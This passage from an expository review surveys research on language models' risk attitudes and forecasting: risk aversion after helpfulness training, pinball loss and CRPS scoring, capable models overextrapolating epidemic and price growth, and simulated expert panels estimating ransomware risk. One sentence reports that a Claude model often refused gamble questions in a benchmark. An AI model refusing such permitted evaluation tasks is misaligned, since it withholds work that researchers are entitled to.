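Training that never mentions gambling can also affect risk-taking. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained Mistral 7B on about 135 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The model had mostly described itself as neutral about risk, but after training it called itself risk-averse 98% of the time. It also invested less when offered a bet with an even chance of doubling its stake or losing it, and telling it to love risk did not fully reverse the change. The bet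 has an average gain of zero, so investing less did not change the model's expected winnings. Each example included both a good and a bad answer, but the model may have been trained only to imitate the good ones, in which case this wasn't strictly preference training.

More recent models haven't all become more cautious. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.29 and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as exactly risk-neutral, presumably because the sure amounts were whole numbers and a risk-neutral player would switch from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models, and Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused.

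They attribute the move towards neutrality to newer models calculating average payoffs. Developers have presumably used human or AI preferences to train all of these models, so it's hard to explain the differences between them by whether a model had preference training. The judges' preferences and the amount of practice each model had at calculation could both matter more. The bets all had even odds, so a model could be perfectly neutral on them and still give a 1% chance the wrong weight.

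## Forecasts of epidemics, prices and attacks

Most of the tests so far asked a model for one probability or one choice. But a hospital preparing for an epidemic needs forecasts of both the number of patients it will probably get and the number it might get if things go badly. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) collected forecasts of this kind from 29 language models. When a quantity grew quickly and then stopped growing, the more capable models often forecast worse than the less capable ones.

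### Five numbers and a score

Each forecast consisted of five numbers, called quantiles: the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The outcome should fall below the 10th percentile 10% of the time and below the 90th percentile 90% of the time. For next month's cases of a disease, a model might forecast 40, 70, 100, 180 and 400. A result above 400 would then be a rare event, with a forecast probability of 10%.

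Researchers can score each number separately with a penalty called the pinball loss. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each case the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each case it is below. With a forecast of 400, the penalty is 90 if there are 500 cases and 10 if there are 300. Raising the forecast by one case lowers the penalty by 0.9 when the outcome is higher and raises it by 0.1 when the outcome is lower, so the forecast with the lowest average penalty is the one that the outcome exceeds 10% of the time.

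The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the forecast as a whole. Imagine asking, for every possible number z, whether the outcome will be z or less, and giving each answer a Brier score. The CRPS adds these scores together:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster is certain of a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

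### Capability and accuracy

Merrill, Lee and Karger first used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities and fight wars. They stopped each game at turn 60 and gave the models a written report of it. The models forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury at seven later points, 30 turns apart.

The researchers compared each model's average CRPS with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In the table, +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

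| What the models forecast | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Game, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Game, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Steady growth, then a crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
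| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent influenza seasons | +0.14 |

The estimate of −0.42 for the game is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The more capable models did worse on the four quantities that could shrink (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) and better on the two that were protected from long declines. Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own.

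### Growth that feeds on itself

To find the cause, the researchers simulated epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. Infections rose faster and faster until a public health measure, introduced between day 70 and day 149, cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The researchers gave the language models the unlabeled numbers for the first 60 days and had them forecast up to 210 more. The models also forecast series that grew by a steady amount and then crashed. More capable models did better on these, even when the crash was permanent, so a crash alone doesn't cause the problem.

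Arithmetic helps explain the difference. If an epidemic with 100 new cases a day grows by 5% a day, it reaches 2.8 million new cases a day after 210 days, although the simulated populations had at most a million people. If it instead grows by five cases a day, it reaches only 1,150. A model that detects exponential growth and keeps extrapolating it can be wrong by a factor of thousands, while a model that doesn't detect it makes a smaller error.

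The models in the main comparison differ in many ways besides capability. Merrill and colleagues ran a more controlled test on two sizes of Llama 3.1, comparing the pretrained version of each with the version Meta trained further. Each version continued 100 lists of epidemic numbers, ten times per list. The table gives the CRPS at 210 days. The trimmed average leaves out the most extreme results.

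| Version | Median | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, pretrained only | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70 billion parameters, finished | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405 billion parameters, pretrained only | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405 billion parameters, finished | 23,000 | 36 quadrillion |

Greater size and later training each increased the error, and together they increased it far more than either did alone. Later training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. At 16 days, the versions differed little. On lists with steady growth and no crash, all four versions had errors of 6 to 7.

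Meta's later training had several parts, and the experiment can't show which of them made the forecasts worse. The training may have made the models' continuations less varied, as Jang and colleagues' work on random picks would suggest, so that fewer of the ten included a downturn. Merrill and colleagues didn't test this.

### Measles and influenza

The researchers chose COVID-19, hyperinflation and house prices before the 2008 crisis because they already knew those trends had broken. These series can show that the failure happens outside simulations, but not how often it would happen to someone who didn't know the trend would break.

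The measles data are better for that purpose. They contain 1,339 series, covering every usable season from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine, in every US state with adequate records. The models were given 12 weeks of cases, starting from the late-summer low. More capable models were clearly better at forecasting two weeks ahead, no better by eight weeks, and worse from 12 weeks on.

Influenza showed no such reversal. The correlation was +0.14 for 50 recent series and +0.22 for explosive epidemics between 1919 and 1951. Only seven models forecast the older epidemics, so only a correlation of about 0.8 or more would have been detectable. Merrill and colleagues think influenza grows too little for the error to appear, since even in the explosive years the typical overshoot was only about threefold. That seems plausible. Influenza also spreads exponentially before it declines, so "rapid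 growth followed by a break" is too broad a description of what causes the failure, and the growth probably has to be steep as well.

### Why a yes-or-no score misses it

More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, with a correlation of +0.45. The researchers also converted the five-number forecasts into answers to yes-or-no questions. For identical forecasts, the correlation was +0.50 by the Brier score and −0.51 by the CRPS, so the format of the questions wasn't responsible for the difference in results.

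An invented example shows how this can happen. Two models forecast an outbreak that turns out to have 100 cases.

| | Forecast | Brier score for "more than 500 cases?" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% chance of 100, 20% chance of 1,000 | 0.04 | 36 |
| Model B | 90% chance of 100, 10% chance of 1 million | 0.01 | 9,999 |

Model B does better on the yes-or-no question because it gave a lower probability to "more than 500". A thousand and a million both count as "more than 500". Model B would do better at any threshold between 100 and 1,000, and worse only at thresholds above 1,000.

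The measles results fit this explanation. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds the researchers tried, which ranged from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual case numbers. Their poor CRPS must therefore come largely from probability they gave to case numbers that few or no outbreaks reached. Most outcome training uses yes-or-no questions, so it might not correct this error.

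### Was the break a rare event?

The break in the trend was common, so these models were not simply neglecting a rare event. It happened in every simulated epidemic, and infections would eventually have fallen anyway as the virus ran out of people to infect. In 91% of the game worlds, the treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak, and territory, population and the number of cities each declined in 35% to 48% of worlds.

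The models still treated some of these declines as rare. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, report that by the last two points in the game, about half of the treasury outcomes were below the forecast 10th percentile, when only one in ten should have been. The models underestimated how likely these low outcomes were, but the outcomes were too common to count as rare events.

The models' 90th-percentile forecasts were usually too low, whereas the story of runaway growth suggests they would be too high. Outcomes should exceed the 90th percentile 10% of the time. They did so 39% of the time for quantities that could shrink, measured at the end of the game, and 79% of the time for measles at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to 10%.

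Merrill and colleagues argue that capable models raise their upper forecasts, which helps in the few cases where the outcome is high but hurts in the rest. Their measles figures don't fit this well, since the outcome was above the 90th percentile in most cases. A smaller number of very large overestimates probably determined the ranking. On measles at 16 weeks, three Mistral models had an average CRPS of around 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 were above 100,000.

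A smaller forecasting error could be more dangerous for a hospital than a larger one because it is harder to notice. A forecast of more patients than there are people is obviously wrong, but an upper limit of 300 patients looks reasonable even when 500 are coming.

### Replaying the same world

In a later experiment, more capable models did forecast more accurately. In a second paper, *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) restarted each simulated world 1,000 times from the same moment with different random numbers, so they could compare forecasts with the whole distribution of outcomes. Across 24 models, capability and accuracy correlated at +0.59 for range forecasts in Freeciv, and the correlation was positive at every distance. In an epidemic simulator, it was +0.75 without vaccination and +0.67 with it.

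Unlike the first study's range forecasts in Freeciv, the new ones left out the treasury, which had shown the clearest reversal, and stopped at turn 210 instead of 270. The new epidemic reports also described the disease, whereas the earlier models were given only numbers. So more capable models can forecast growth better if they have enough information, although a simple epidemic equation using the same report still beat 17 of the 24.

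The upper forecasts were again too low. Outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile 25% of the time, but they did so 56% of the time in Freeciv at 150 turns and 82% of the time in the historical measles data at 20 weeks.

The same paper has the most direct test of rare events. The researchers ran 15 cities in Micropolis, an open-source version of *SimCity*, where disasters can strike at random. They asked models to forecast 940 events with true probabilities of 5% or less, averaging 1.5%. Every model overestimated them, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. None did better than a forecaster who always answered 5%. The more capable models overestimated less.

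Some of this overestimation may come from how the researchers chose the events. The models saw only a report, while the true probabilities depended on the full state of the simulation. Suppose two cities look identical in the report, but a disaster has a 1% chance in one and a 19% chance in the other. The best forecast for both is 10%. If the researchers then keep only events with a true probability of 5% or less, only the first city remains, and the forecast looks ten times too high. But the choice of events probably isn't the whole explanation, because eight of the models did no better than a forecast based on how often similar events happened in other cities.

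The models therefore gave unlikely events too much probability when a question named them, and too little when the models had to account for them in a range. The two kinds of question covered different events, so the contrast may be less sharp than it looks. Researchers could check by asking a model for the 10th percentile of a treasury. In a new conversation, they could then ask how likely the treasury is to fall below that number, and a consistent model would answer 10%.

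### Knowing about a crisis and using the knowledge

The hyperinflation forecasts show that a model can have information about a danger without using it well. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to the economy during each of the 12 episodes, and the models identified the inflation crisis in 46 of 48 answers. The other two answers described Indonesia's boom before its currency collapsed in late 1997, which was accurate for those years. Yet naming the data in the prompt did not change the correlation for hyperinflation.

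The correlation is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because it compares them with each other and could stay the same even if every model's forecasts improved. Predicting that prices will keep rising is also reasonable when a model has identified hyperinflation. The model needs information about how such episodes end, and the 48 questions didn't cover that.

Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning about Brazil in the late 1980s is a better example. The model wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", which was the right possibility, but gave it almost no influence. It followed the trend instead, and its middle forecast was about seven million times too high. People can also neglect a disaster they know is possible, but their neglect shows in what they do. The model's error was in the forecast itself, so it underestimated the possibility rather than underweighting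 it.

Describing the data in the prompt helped much more with epidemics. For COVID-19, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39 when the prompt gave the country and the starting date, but the models may simply have remembered the pandemic. For measles, the researchers added one sentence saying the numbers came from a communicable disease, without naming the disease, place or year. The correlation at 20 weeks moved from −0.50 to −0.08, which suggests the models could use general knowledge that epidemics peak and decline.

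### Simulated experts on cyberattacks

Some risks have no past data to extrapolate from. To estimate how much AI will help criminals, for example, researchers usually ask a panel of experts. In a Delphi study, the experts give estimates separately, learn what the others think and then revise their answers. This can take months, so researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models.

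Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, had nine security experts estimate the risk of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. They calculated the yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

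The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These errors multiply, so if all three quantities are half what they should be, the total is an eighth of the correct figure. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much.

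The human experts also left more room for extreme losses as the imagined AI became more capable, while the simulated ones showed no clear pattern. Leaving out extreme losses lowers the estimated average. If an attack usually costs $100,000 but has a 5% chance of costing $10 million, the average cost is $595,000, but an estimator who ignores the extreme case would put it at $100,000. In two of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that current AI would reduce the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical. Of the cyberattack results, this comes closest to neglect of a rare disaster.

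In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested other models on the same ransomware study and an earlier malware study. In the malware study, experts estimated an AI-assisted attacker's chance of success at five levels of AI ability. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Claude gave higher estimates than people did, so models don't always rate the danger lower.

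One disagreement about ransomware turned out to be a misunderstanding. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the payment is $550,000. The question was meant to be about the $550,000, but most of the simulated experts started from 30% of it, or $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level, and Claude's estimates were at most 1.7 times the median. The same misunderstanding might explain some of the low estimates from Murray and colleagues' simulated experts.

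Models also gave lower estimates than scientists for melting ice sheets. In a strong-warming scenario, both panels expected the melting to raise sea levels by about 65 mm by 2050, while scientists had estimated 120 mm. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) had five models and 50 security professionals rate a fictional supplier's risk from 0 to 10, based on its answers about 18 security topics. The models consistently rated the risk lower than the professionals did. However, there was no correct rating, and a score out of ten isn't a probability.

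Agreement within a simulated panel means little, because its members are the same model with different instructions. In the ransomware study, the estimates of experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 after they saw a summary of each other's views. Changing the model shifted the estimates by 4.8 points, and this gap barely shrank after the experts saw the summary.

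Few of these probabilities were small. In the malware study, the estimates ran from about 27% to 82%, so agreement with experts there doesn't show that a model can recognise a risk of 1 in 1,000. Small probabilities in these calculations come mostly from multiplying larger ones. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time. Overestimating each step at 60% gives nearly 8%, about two and a half times the correct figure.

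### What it takes to check a small probability

Models and experts can agree about a rare event and both be wrong. Testing their forecasts requires observed cases, and the number needed rises quickly as the event becomes rarer.

If an event has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest probability that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing, known as the 95% upper bound. For small p it is approximately

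−ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an event hasn't occurred in 300 cases, its probability is probably below 1%. To conclude that it is probably below 1 in 1,000, we need about 3,000 cases without the event.

| Claim about the probability | Cases needed if the event never happens | Cases needed if it happens once |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
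| Below 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Even a correct claim can easily fail this test. If the true risk is 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing no events in 3,000 cases is only 22%. Estimating a probability takes more data than putting a limit on it. Measuring a risk of 0.1% to within about half its value would take around 15 events, or about 15,000 cases.

The cases also have to be independent. If some catastrophe never occurred in the 1,339 measles series, the formula would put its probability below about 0.2% per series. But those series come from only 35 seasons, and a bad year could affect many states at once. If we count each season as one case, the bound is about 8%. For the 12 hyperinflations it would be 22%.

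Tests of AI models have the same limit. Cybench, one of the benchmarks in the cyberattack studies, has 40 tasks. An AI that failed all of them could still succeed at 7% of similar tasks.

A simulator can supply as many cases as researchers want. Lee and colleagues had 826 questions about Micropolis in which the event never happened in 1,000 replays, so the upper bound on each event's probability is about 0.3%. A replay takes roughly a tenth of a second, so a single processor core could run 3,000 in under six minutes. Checking a risk of one in a million would take about four days. But replays show only what happens in the simulator, and a real city may have dangers that the simulator's designers left out.

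Another approach is to split a rare event into steps that are common enough to test. If an attack needs three independent steps and each succeeds 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, and testers could check each step with a few hundred attempts. But the steps may depend on each other. An attacker skilled enough to manage the first step may find the other two easy, so the attack could succeed almost 10% of the time. Murray and colleagues therefore asked for the probability of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. To check those answers, testers would need enough attackers who had completed the earlier steps.
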